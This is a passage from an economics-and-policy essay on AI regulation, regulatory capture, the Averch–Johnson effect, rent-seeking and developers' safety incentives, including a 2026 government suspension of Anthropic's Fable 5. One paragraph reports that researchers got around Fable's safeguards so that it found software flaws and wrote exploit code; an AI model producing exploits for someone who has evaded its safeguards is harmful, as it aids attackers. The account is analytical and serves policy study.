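The prospects for a ceiling worsened after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan then proposed turning her bill's ceiling into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

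This gives outsiders a way to test the companies' motives. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which includes compulsory audits. If OpenAI still supports the bill with a floor, it is accepting the federal duties without relief from state rules. If it withdraws its support, pre-emption was probably a large part of what it wanted.

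Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was "a strong federal law", and its draft bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A weak federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would save money for Anthropic, but also for its large competitors.

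### Approval before release and the suspension of Fable

Licences and other approvals can protect an incumbent more than audits can, because they delay releases. Suppose approval takes six months. An incumbent can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a newcomer with no approved model has nothing to sell and must still pay its staff. The charters in Jayapal's proposal and the licences Altman suggested in 2023 would have this effect unless small developers were exempt. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes to the FRONTIER Act a power to halt dangerous models after release, which does not impose the same delay on every developer.

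In June 2026 the American government showed that it could control a release without any licensing law. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

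Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied, based on its own tests, that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models.

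The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to software as not an export. It also notes that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

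On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls four days later. That was 18 days after the suspension of Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction, a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

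The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic had captured its regulator, since the government acted suddenly and against the company's wishes. But an informal restriction like this can still favour large developers. Anthropic kept selling its other models during the suspension. If Fable had been bringing in $10 million a day, the suspension would have cost about $180 million in sales, which could put a startup with a single product out of business.

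Gaining approval also took resources. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, an automated filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power. It also proposed a shared voluntary standard for the industry. If officials come to expect all this from every frontier developer, smaller ones will struggle to match it. Working so closely with Anthropic's engineers could also expose officials to cultural capture.

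A company can't know in advance whether it will receive an order of this kind, as it could with a published threshold. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its draft bill would create such a process, requiring a court order and setting a high bar for harm. It would also stop every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is correct, the case for the June suspension would have fallen far short of that bar.

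These limits may be a reasonable response to a badly handled order, a regulated company taking a power away from its regulator, or both. The court requirement protects any developer from an arbitrary order, but a safety reason for barring every other agency from acting, even in an emergency, is harder to find.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Campaigns for strict rules often attract both people who believe in the rules and people who profit from them. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers did not have to argue for it in public.

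Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from startups and open-source competitors as the bootleggers. He was describing his opponents, and the comparison leaves out that a chief executive can both believe in the danger and profit from the rule. Some supporters of the state laws are neither safety campaigners nor AI companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

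Even when some companies support a rule for profit, those who support it on moral grounds may be right. In the two-company example, the rule that costs the rival $12 a unit also costs customers $254 through higher prices and reduced sales, and it reduces the two companies' combined profits by $214. These losses total $468. If the rule prevents $600 of harm to other people, it is worth keeping even though it raises the incumbent's profit by $111.

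However, a rule that exempts the rival might be better, because it reduces society's loss from $468 to $101. Covering the rival is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents at least another $367 of harm. It may well do so if the rival's model is as dangerous as the incumbent's, but if the model is small and harmless, covering the rival mainly protects the incumbent. The same comparison supports a threshold based on what models can do, though computing power is only a rough measure of that.

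Yandle's idea is most useful when the two groups disagree, as they did over Anthropic's draft bill, because the details then show what each wants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The provisions they objected to would lighten regulation for every large developer, which is not how Andreessen's bootleggers would shut out a startup. If the revised bill lowers the standard for halting a model, or lets other agencies act in an emergency, the advocates will have had real influence over the company.

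## Why protected firms may use more resources than they need

A company that wins protection from competitors earns extra profit, but higher costs can use up much of it. If a regulator ties the company's permitted profit to its capital, the company has a reason to buy too much capital. If nobody forces costs down, managers may let them rise because they prefer a larger staff or an easier job. Companies may also spend the extra profit on competing for the protection. People often call all of these "waste", but shareholders gain from the extra capital and lose when managers let costs rise, so evidence of one problem is not evidence of the other.

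### The Averch–Johnson effect

American regulators traditionally let electricity and telephone companies charge enough to cover their running costs and earn a fair return on their capital, such as power stations and cables. Regulators usually set this return a little above the cost of capital, which is the return investors require, because they can't measure the cost of capital exactly and a company that earned less could not raise money. Averch and Johnson (1962), in "Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint", showed that a company regulated in this way does not produce at the lowest cost.

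Suppose the company has K dollars of capital and employs L workers at a wage of w. Its revenue, R, depends on both. The regulator's limit is

(R − wL) / K ≤ s

The company wants the highest profit, R − wL − rK, that the limit allows. To find it, economists maximise

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ measures how tightly the limit binds. If the regulator let the company earn one more dollar, its profit would rise by λ dollars. λ is 0 when the limit makes no difference and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

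Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, where R_K is the extra revenue from another dollar of capital. This rearranges to

R_K = r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

An unregulated company would stop buying capital once another dollar of it brought in only r. The regulated company keeps buying capital past that point, as if it cost less than it does. For example, if r is 8 percent, s is 10 percent and λ is 0.5, the company acts as if capital cost 6 percent. It chooses labour by the same rule as an unregulated company, since the derivative with respect to L gives R_L = w.

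The table applies these numbers to a company that can produce the same amount of electricity in two ways.

| | Less capital, more labour | More capital, less labour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1,000 million | $1,500 million |
| Wages per year | $100 million | $68 million |
| True yearly cost, with capital at 8% | $180 million | $188 million |
| Yearly cost if capital cost 6% | $160 million | $158 million |
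| Permitted revenue, with a 10% return | $200 million | $218 million |
| Profit above the cost of capital | $20 million | $30 million |

The company chooses the method that uses more capital, although it costs $8 million a year more. Customers pay an extra $18 million, of which $10 million is profit and $8 million is waste.

A regulator that lowers s toward r makes the distortion worse, although the formula seems to suggest that setting s equal to r would remove it. The lecture note *The Averch-Johnson Effect* lists this misreading among several common mistakes. As s approaches r, λ approaches 1, so the denominator of the fraction shrinks along with the numerator. When s equals r, the company makes the same profit whatever it does and has no reason to keep any cost down. A very generous s removes the distortion, because the limit no longer binds and the company behaves like an ordinary monopolist.

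A regulated company may produce more or less than an unregulated monopolist, because it uses more capital but may use less labour. The company does not usually buy equipment that does nothing, a practice called gold plating. Gold plating is profitable only when selling more would reduce the company's revenue, because useless capital then raises the permitted profit without requiring the company to cut prices.

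Averch and Johnson applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry and saw a danger to competitors as well as customers. A regulated company could enter a second regulated market and lose money there, because the capital it used there would raise the total profit it could earn. It might then drive out more efficient companies that had no other market from which to cover their losses.

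### Evidence from electricity

Economists who tested the model on American power companies in the 1970s got different results. Léon Courville (1974), Robert Spann (1974) and Craig Petersen (1975) found signs of too much capital, while William Boyes (1976) found none. *The Averch-Johnson Effect* calls the evidence broadly suggestive but says that different types of power plant are hard to compare, since the choice of plant is part of the decision about capital. It also notes that American utilities rarely charged more at busy times. Higher peak prices would have reduced the need for new power stations, so a company that profited from building them had little reason to raise peak prices.

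The model also leaves out two limits on the effect. Regulators can inspect investment projects and refuse to count wasteful ones. They also take time to approve higher prices, and while a company waits, it keeps any cost savings as profit.

Studies of deregulation offer a better comparison, because some American states stopped regulating the profits of power plants and others did not. Meredith Fowlie (2010) examined how plants responded to limits on nitrogen oxide pollution, and Steve Cicala (2015) examined how they bought fuel and reduced sulphur pollution. In both studies, plants whose profits depended on their capital were more likely to choose capital-intensive pollution controls. The deregulated plants in Cicala's study also paid less for coal. Coal is not capital, so the Averch–Johnson effect cannot explain why regulated plants paid more for it. Regulated plants may have bargained less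 hard because they could pass the cost on to customers.

The pollution findings are relevant to safety spending because they concern money that companies spent to reduce harm. Regulated plants invested more in clean equipment, but the total amount of nitrogen oxide pollution depended on the number of permits the government issued. A plant that polluted less could sell its spare permits to one that polluted more, so the extra spending changed where the pollution happened more than how much there was.

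### A spending quota for health insurers

The American health reform of 2010 gave insurers a different reason to let their costs rise. Since 2011 an insurer has had to spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical claims on plans for individuals and small companies, and 85 percent on plans for large ones. If it spends less, it must refund the difference. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims on an individual plan owes its customers $1.

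Legislators hoped this "80/20 rule" would lower premiums, but it limits what an insurer can keep for administration and profit as a share of premiums, not in dollars. An insurer with $80 in claims can charge $100 and keep $20. If claims rise to $88, it can charge $110 and keep $22, provided its customers will pay. Bargaining with hospitals to bring claims down to $72 would reduce the amount it can keep to $18. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) showed in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* that this is mathematically the Averch–Johnson problem with medical claims in place of capital.

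They then used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that already met the new rule with insurers that had historically spent too little to meet it. In the individual market, the rule increased claims by 7 percent at the insurers it affected. The estimate for the group market was 2 percent, but imprecise. Premiums hardly changed, so insurers met the quota mainly by paying out more. Relabelling administrative costs as medical ones couldn't explain the result, because administrative spending fell by far less than claims rose.

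The evidence supports only part of the theory. Affected insurers lost a reason to control costs, as the model predicts, but they did not raise premiums enough to maintain their margins. The comparison also can't detect effects the reform had on all insurers.

Higher claims also do not prove waste. Insurers may have covered more treatment or paid doctors more for the same treatment, and Cicala and colleagues could not tell which. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the money had probably reduced what patients paid themselves. The government agency in charge of the rule was more confident, and calculated savings for customers by applying the old ratios of claims to premiums to the new, higher claims. In doing so, it assumed that the rule had no effect on claims, which is in dispute.

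Some people propose requiring AI developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety. Such a rule could similarly weaken developers' interest in cheaper safety tests.

### Organisational slack

A company can let its costs rise even when no regulator rewards it for doing so. In a 1966 article, *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Harvey Leibenstein called the gap between a company's actual costs and the lowest possible ones "X-inefficiency". He gave the example of two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one had produced twice as much as workers at the other. When new managers took over the less productive refinery, it began to improve quickly with the same workers.

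Leibenstein thought people work less hard and search less carefully for savings when competition is weak, which is known as X-inefficiency. Critics replied that this described the problem without explaining it. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, dismissed X-inefficiency as having no firm theoretical basis. Stigler objected that a manager who works less gets more leisure, so some of the apparent waste benefits someone.

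Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964) that managers care about profit but also like having more staff and larger budgets, which bring status and security. They therefore spend more on these than shareholders would choose, a habit economists call expense preference.

Suppose a department with S employees earns the company 40S − S² thousand dollars a year after paying their salaries. Shareholders would want 20 employees, which maximizes profit at $400,000. A manager who values each additional employee as much as $4,000 of profit will hire 22, and profit falls only to $396,000. A 10 percent larger staff costs the shareholders 1 percent of the department's profit, so they may not notice.

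Competition limits how many people the manager can employ. If the department had to contribute $390,000 a year for the company to survive, it could have at most 23 employees. A protected company that needed nothing from the department could let it grow to 40 employees before the department lost money.

Overinvestment under the Averch–Johnson effect raises a regulated company's profit, while the extra staff in Williamson's model of expense preference reduce it. Shareholders would therefore approve of an extra power station but would object to the extra staff if they knew about them. The two effects can look alike to an outsider, and Czamanski (1980) discussed them in the same chapter of a report on utility regulation.

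Employees can also share in a rent through higher pay. Nancy Rose's *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (1987) examined American trucking, where licences had kept out new companies since the 1930s. Under regulation, unionised drivers earned about 50 percent more than other drivers. After Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980, the difference fell to less than 30 percent. Such higher pay makes freight more expensive, but it isn't waste in the same sense as an idle power station, because it transfers money from customers to drivers without using more drivers or trucks.

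### What managers did when takeovers became harder

Managers' behavior when shareholders lose some control over them can show what managers want. A badly run company risks a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys its shares and replaces the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made this harder. A buyer with a large stake had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed in advance. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and sold the target's assets to repay their loans, so the delay made many takeovers impossible to finance.

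Some of these laws look like examples of capture. Typically, a single company that feared a takeover asked for the law, and legislators often passed it in an emergency session. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports that Arizona's law became known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it.

A company falls under the corporate law of the state where it is registered, even if its factories are elsewhere. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by a company registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first factory's managers gained protection, though both factories faced the same local economy.

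Wages in protected factories rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff. Companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so their size did not change significantly. Productivity and profitability fell. Capital spending stayed the same, which counts against the idea that managers left to themselves will expand their companies for the sake of size. The managers seem to have preferred what the economist John Hicks called a quiet life, without the trouble of closing factories or arguing over pay.

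Shareholders supervised these managers less, but many still faced strong competitors. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used the same laws to separate the effects of shareholder supervision and competition. In the fifth of industries with the most concentrated sales, protected companies' yearly return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop given an average return of 7.4 percent. In the fifth with the least concentrated sales, it fell by only 0.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

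Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose only where competition was weak. Share prices in concentrated industries fell by about half a percent around the first newspaper reports of the laws, while those in competitive industries barely moved. Giroud and Mueller found no sign that companies had merely changed how they reported their profits. These results are the best evidence here that slack requires both weak competition and weak shareholders.

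There is some doubt about how much the laws added to companies' protection from takeovers. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018) that companies had other defences, whose strength depended on court rulings and other state laws. Some companies may therefore have been safe before their state passed its law. That makes the size of the effects uncertain, though it does not obviously explain why they appeared only in concentrated industries.

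### How the fight for a rent can use it up

Slack wastes part of a rent after a company has won it, while rent dissipation is the share used up in the struggle to win it. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Tullock explained the idea by comparing monopoly to burglary. Society still has a radio after a burglar steals it, but the burglar has spent time learning to pick locks, and his neighbours have spent money on better locks. Companies that seek a monopoly, and customers who resist it, use up resources similarly.

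The monopolist in the earlier pricing example made a profit of $1,600, while customers who stopped buying because of the high price lost $800 in benefit. Economists traditionally counted only the $800 as a cost to society, since the $1,600 moved from customers to the company. But if companies spent $1,600 competing for the monopoly, the full cost would be $2,400.

Anne Krueger described in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) how some governments gave import licences to factories in proportion to their capacity. Companies expanded factories that already had idle machines, because a bigger factory brought more licences. Krueger estimated that rents from import licences in Turkey were worth about 15 percent of the country's output in 1968.

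Posner worked out when companies competing for a rent would spend its full value. Suppose ten companies compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, with equal chances of winning. If they are indifferent to risk, each will spend up to $100,000, so together they spend the full $1 million. The winner makes a large profit, and the losers' spending is easy to overlook. This result requires that anyone can enter the contest and that what companies buy to compete doesn't get more expensive as demand for it rises.

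It also assumes that the struggle produces nothing useful, which is rarely quite true. Posner's own example was the American airline industry, where the regulator set minimum fares. The studies he collected put fares 66 percent above the competitive level on average, so a flight that would have cost $100 under competition cost $166. The airlines could not attract passengers with lower fares, so they competed on service until carrying a passenger cost them about $166 too, which left their profits no higher than normal. Passengers liked the better service but would not have chosen to pay that much for it.

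Posner put the total cost of airline regulation at about 20 percent of the industry's revenue. His calculation assumes that the airlines used up the whole rent, so it isn't evidence that they did. The airlines' normal profits are better evidence of that.

Several things can keep a rent from being used up. In Tullock's contest, two equal companies together spend only half of the rent, while ten spend 90 percent. A dominant company also keeps nearly all of it when its opponents are disorganised, like the ten startups in the earlier example. If the government auctions a licence, the winning bid goes to the public instead of paying for lobbyists. A bribe transfers money without using anything up, but Krueger and Posner both saw that people would then spend time and money competing for the official jobs that bring in bribes.

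A rent can also survive when companies cannot buy what they need to win it. Posner observed that some American labour unions admitted only white workers or the sons of members. This was unjust, but it gave other workers no reason to spend money trying to get in. Similarly, companies would waste less on competing for an AI licence if only existing developers could hold it than if the procedure were open. But the restriction would protect incumbents more completely, so low waste does not show that a rule is fair.

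Posner concluded that a company with monopoly power has little left to spend on its social responsibilities if it has already used up its rent in winning the monopoly, though people often assume it can afford to spend more. Protected profits can therefore pay for AI safety only if developers keep a good part of the rent. Some might, since the winner of an uncertain contest can end up with far more than it spent.

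### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

No regulator limits AI developers' return on capital, so the Averch–Johnson effect does not apply to them directly. It does apply to many of the electricity companies that supply their data centres. These companies earn a permitted return on every power station they build, so they have a reason to accept a developer's highest forecast of its electricity needs.

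Government contracts that reimburse a developer's costs would come closer to the way power companies are regulated. If the developer also received a percentage of whatever it spent, it would have an even stronger reason to overspend than a regulated power company. American law forbids the federal government to sign such contracts, but the government can agree to pay all allowable costs plus a fixed fee. A developer with an $8 million fee would then receive the same fee whether the work cost $100 million or $120 million. It would gain nothing by either overspending or saving, which encourages slack more than investment. Because officials usually set the fee with the expected cost in mind, the developer would also benefit from a high initial cost estimate.

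Such contracts are unlikely to shape how the leading developers behave today. The American defence department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, a small sum next to what these companies spend on computing.

Slack is more plausible, though only one of its two conditions clearly holds. Outside shareholders have limited control over several leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and a nonprofit foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since the company restructured in 2025. A hostile takeover of either company would be close to impossible. But competition among the leading developers is strong, and Giroud and Mueller found that protecting managers from takeovers had almost no effect in competitive industries. Developers that lose money must also keep raising money from investors, which puts some pressure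 on managers even without the threat of a takeover.

The pressure to cut waste weakens when investors are eager. A developer that can raise billions of dollars on the strength of its latest model may tolerate duplicated projects and oversized departments for a while. This slack would come from easy access to capital, and it would disappear when investors became cautious, even if every AI rule stayed in force.

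High pay at AI companies isn't good evidence of slack. In the takeover studies, managers protected from takeovers paid employees more because it made their own lives easier. AI developers pay researchers so much largely because competitors would otherwise hire them. High pay would indicate slack only if it lasted after competition for researchers weakened.

Developers compete for rents, but political spending uses up only a small part of them. Posner's point about forgotten losers can't explain why this spending is so small, because lobbying reports and election filings also cover the losing side. If AI developers are using up a rent that rules protect, they are probably doing it as the airlines did, by competing for customers. If a licence kept out newcomers but the five leaders kept building larger models to win business from one another, their costs could rise until they earned only normal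 profits. Losses at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't prove that the rules give them no protection.

Developers could also compete for government approval by offering resources. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government after the Fable suspension are useful if they help officials find dangerous flaws. But if officials came to favour whichever developer offered the most, each would have a reason to offer more than the testing required, much like the factories that expanded to obtain import licences.

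### Computing costs and competition

Computing is the most visible place to look for excess spending, because the leading developers buy so many chips and data centres. In Averch and Johnson's sense, a company uses too much capital if it could produce the same output more cheaply with less capital and more labour. High spending alone does not establish this. Nobody can train a frontier model by hiring more people in place of chips, so a developer may need enormous amounts of capital even if it wastes none.

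Competition can make developers spend more than is best for society, even without regulation. Suppose the company that builds the best model will earn an extra $100 billion. In Tullock's contest model, five equal developers would spend a total of $80 billion competing for it, and four would fail. Much of their work would duplicate the others'. Some of it would still be useful, as in a patent race, and customers would get better models sooner.

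Now suppose a strict licence leaves only two of the five firms in the market. Together they would spend $50 billion on the race, so protection would reduce computing costs. It would also give the two firms a valuable position to defend, and they might spend some of the savings on lobbyists. In this case, the heavier spending on computing would come from competition, so it would be wrong to attribute all heavy spending to capture.

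Changes in competition should show whether a developer buys computing power to keep up with its competitors or because it has slack. If it is trying to keep up, it should buy less when a competitor leaves the market or falls behind. If it has slack, the slack should grow, because managers would face less pressure to control costs. Unit costs can also help distinguish the two. A developer in a race tries hard to get more work out of each chip, whereas one with slack would pay more than its competitors to answer the same question with an equally good model.

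Part of the money developers spend doesn't use up resources. When several developers bid for a limited supply of advanced chips, the price rises and Nvidia earns more, but the number of chips hardly changes in the short run. The same applies to researchers whose pay doubles when they change employers. Posner's assumption that companies can buy what they need at constant cost fails here, so some of the rent goes to suppliers and staff instead of being wasted.

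Slack could also fund safety work, since a manager who likes large departments might like a large safety department. The takeover studies did not measure safety spending, but they found that protected managers paid their staff more and avoided difficult decisions. A company with money to spare can easily hire safety researchers, but a manager who wants a quiet life would put off the decision to delay a profitable model because of what those researchers discover.

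## Whether market power raises or lowers safety spending

A developer protected from competition can have spare money for safety work, but it also needs a reason to spend it. One possible reason is that it has more profit to lose in a disaster than a company in a crowded market. But it also has fewer rivals to take its customers if it is careless. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much an accident costs the company that causes it, and political influence can change that cost.

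### Profit that a disaster would destroy

Suppose a developer will earn a future profit of V unless its AI causes a disaster, in which case it earns nothing. It can choose p, its chance of avoiding the disaster, at a cost of kp²/2. Each improvement costs more than the last, because the developer removes the easiest risks first. Its expected profit is

pV − kp²/2

The developer keeps raising p until the extra cost, kp, equals the extra expected profit, V. It therefore chooses

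p = V/k

A disaster would also do harm worth H to other people. With that harm included, the socially optimal p is (V + H)/k.

If k is 200, V is 100 and H is 80, in millions of dollars, the developer chooses a 0.5 probability of avoiding disaster, while society wants 0.9. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but no real company would knowingly accept an even chance of disaster. If competition cuts V to 40, the developer chooses only 0.2. A rent can therefore make a developer more careful, though not as careful as society would like.

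| Situation | Developer's loss in a disaster ($ million) | Chance of avoiding it | Safety spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected market | 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Competitive market | 40 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Protected market, but the developer keeps 70 percent of its profit after a disaster | 30 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Protected market, and the developer pays for all the harm | 180 | 0.9 | 81 |

Protection from competition makes the developer careful only if a disaster would take the protected profit away. If a captured agency would never withdraw the developer's licence, the developer might keep 70 percent of its profit after a disaster. It would then take less care than a company in a competitive market that stood to lose everything.

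That guarantee would raise the developer's expected earnings from $25 million, after paying for safety, to about $72 million, so the developer would spend up to $47 million on influence to get it. It would then cut its safety spending from $25 million to about $2 million, even if it could afford both safety and influence. The expected harm to other people would rise from $40 million to $68 million.

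Even an honest agency might hesitate to close a company that hospitals and banks depend on. Customers with no good alternative might also stay after an accident. A dominant developer with a large profit may therefore stand to lose only a small part of it in an accident.

A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care, whether or not its market is protected. However, a company can't pay more than it has, so a rich developer may have more to fear from lawsuits than a startup close to bankruptcy. Limits on liability weaken this incentive, as the legal defence in the early version of California's SB 813 could have done.

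Official penalties for AI developers are still small, as the maximum fines in Illinois and the brief suspension of Fable show. Lost customers and lawsuits could cost developers much more, but only if people find out what happened and can prove who caused it.

### A race with a single winner

Competition can also make developers careless by giving them a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

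Each of the n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

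Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

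The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to make up for it, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close does the same to stay ahead.

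When everyone's capability is public, the size of the lead determines how careful the winner is. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below s − Δ. It would rather let the leader win if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, the value it puts on the leader's success. The leader can therefore choose

s = Δ/e

again up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader that is half a unit ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one that is a full unit ahead takes them all. In this model, a rule that held back the runner-up would make the leader safer even if the leader had lobbied for the rule purely to protect its profits.

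More competitors can reduce the danger in one case. When teams know only their own capability and μ is 8, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 1.6 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk without removing any competitors. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent for five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Amodei's proposed slowdown has a similar purpose. The antitrust protection that OpenAI lobbied for might help with such a slowdown, but it could also help companies agree on prices.

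The model assumes a single prize and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone, including the company responsible. Lobbying could not save the winner's profit after such a disaster, so regulatory capture doesn't matter in the model. But most AI accidents will be smaller, and developers compete for customers again with every new release. The model also treats safety purely as a delay, whereas some safety research makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell.

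### How concentration can increase the danger

A company that doesn't have to hurry may still build dangerous systems sooner because it has more money. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, accept that competition can lead developers to neglect safety research. But they point out that a few companies earning monopoly profits could afford to develop more powerful models faster than many companies with small profits. Large buyers could also corner the supply of chips and researchers.

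Suppose, in the model of forfeitable profit, that the protected developer uses its extra money to build a system that could do $200 million of harm instead of $80 million. It still chooses a safety level of 0.5, because the additional harm falls on other people. The expected harm is then $100 million, more than the $64 million from the less careful company in a competitive market.

Concentration also means that a flaw in one model can affect businesses in many industries at once, if they all rely on it. That reliance would make officials more reluctant to suspend the model, so the developer would be less likely to lose its licence.

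Vipra and Korinek also see some advantages in concentration. A monopolist charges more and sells less, so fewer people are exposed to whatever harm its product does, and, as Altman also argued, a few developers are easier to monitor. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers and, because competition may still be weak, regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability. They warn that such high financial stakes could increase lobbying and regulatory capture, which would weaken the standards. If utility-style regulation also limited developers' return on capital, it would bring in the Averch–Johnson effect. (The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though it says donors do not influence its findings.)

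### The customer who decides a monopolist's quality

A monopolist may also provide too little safety for its own customers. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Michael Spence, 1975) showed that a monopolist sets quality to suit the customer closest to not buying, because that customer limits the price it can charge everyone.

Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which a company can sell x units of quality q. If it improves quality slightly, it can raise the price by P_q, the amount that its least eager customer would pay for the improvement. Because it can charge this on every unit, its revenue grows by

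x × P_q(x, q)

The socially best choice depends instead on what the improvement is worth to all customers combined. For a given number of sales, the monopolist therefore provides too little quality if its average customer values the improvement more than its least eager customer does.

Suppose a developer sells an AI service to 100 companies at a single price, and a safety improvement would cost it $500,000. The average customer would pay $8,000 for the improvement, so it is worth $800,000 to them all. But if the least eager customer would pay only $3,000 more, the developer can't raise the price by more than that without losing that customer. The increase would bring in $300,000, so the developer does not make the improvement.

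The developer can also err by spending more on safety than its customers want. The least eager customer might be a cautious hospital that would pay $6,000 for the improvement, while the average customer would pay $4,000. The developer could then collect $600,000 for an improvement worth $400,000 to its customers. It is hard to say which case is more common in AI. Many casual users care little about reliability, but caution is also a common reason for not buying AI.

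If some customers want a safer service, a rival can sell it to them, or a monopolist can offer several versions at different prices. Neither option protects people harmed by an AI they never bought, because customers have no reason to pay for those people's protection.

Spence saw some merit in limiting a monopolist's return on capital when better quality requires more capital, because the Averch–Johnson effect could offset the monopolist's tendency to provide too little quality. An AI developer regulated this way might run more tests that need a lot of computing power, though not necessarily more that need expert staff.

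### Competition among companies that use AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition generally encourages safety investment, but the competitors in its model are an AI developer's customers. A single developer supplies a language model to two or more competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation.

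The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can pay for more safety training before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

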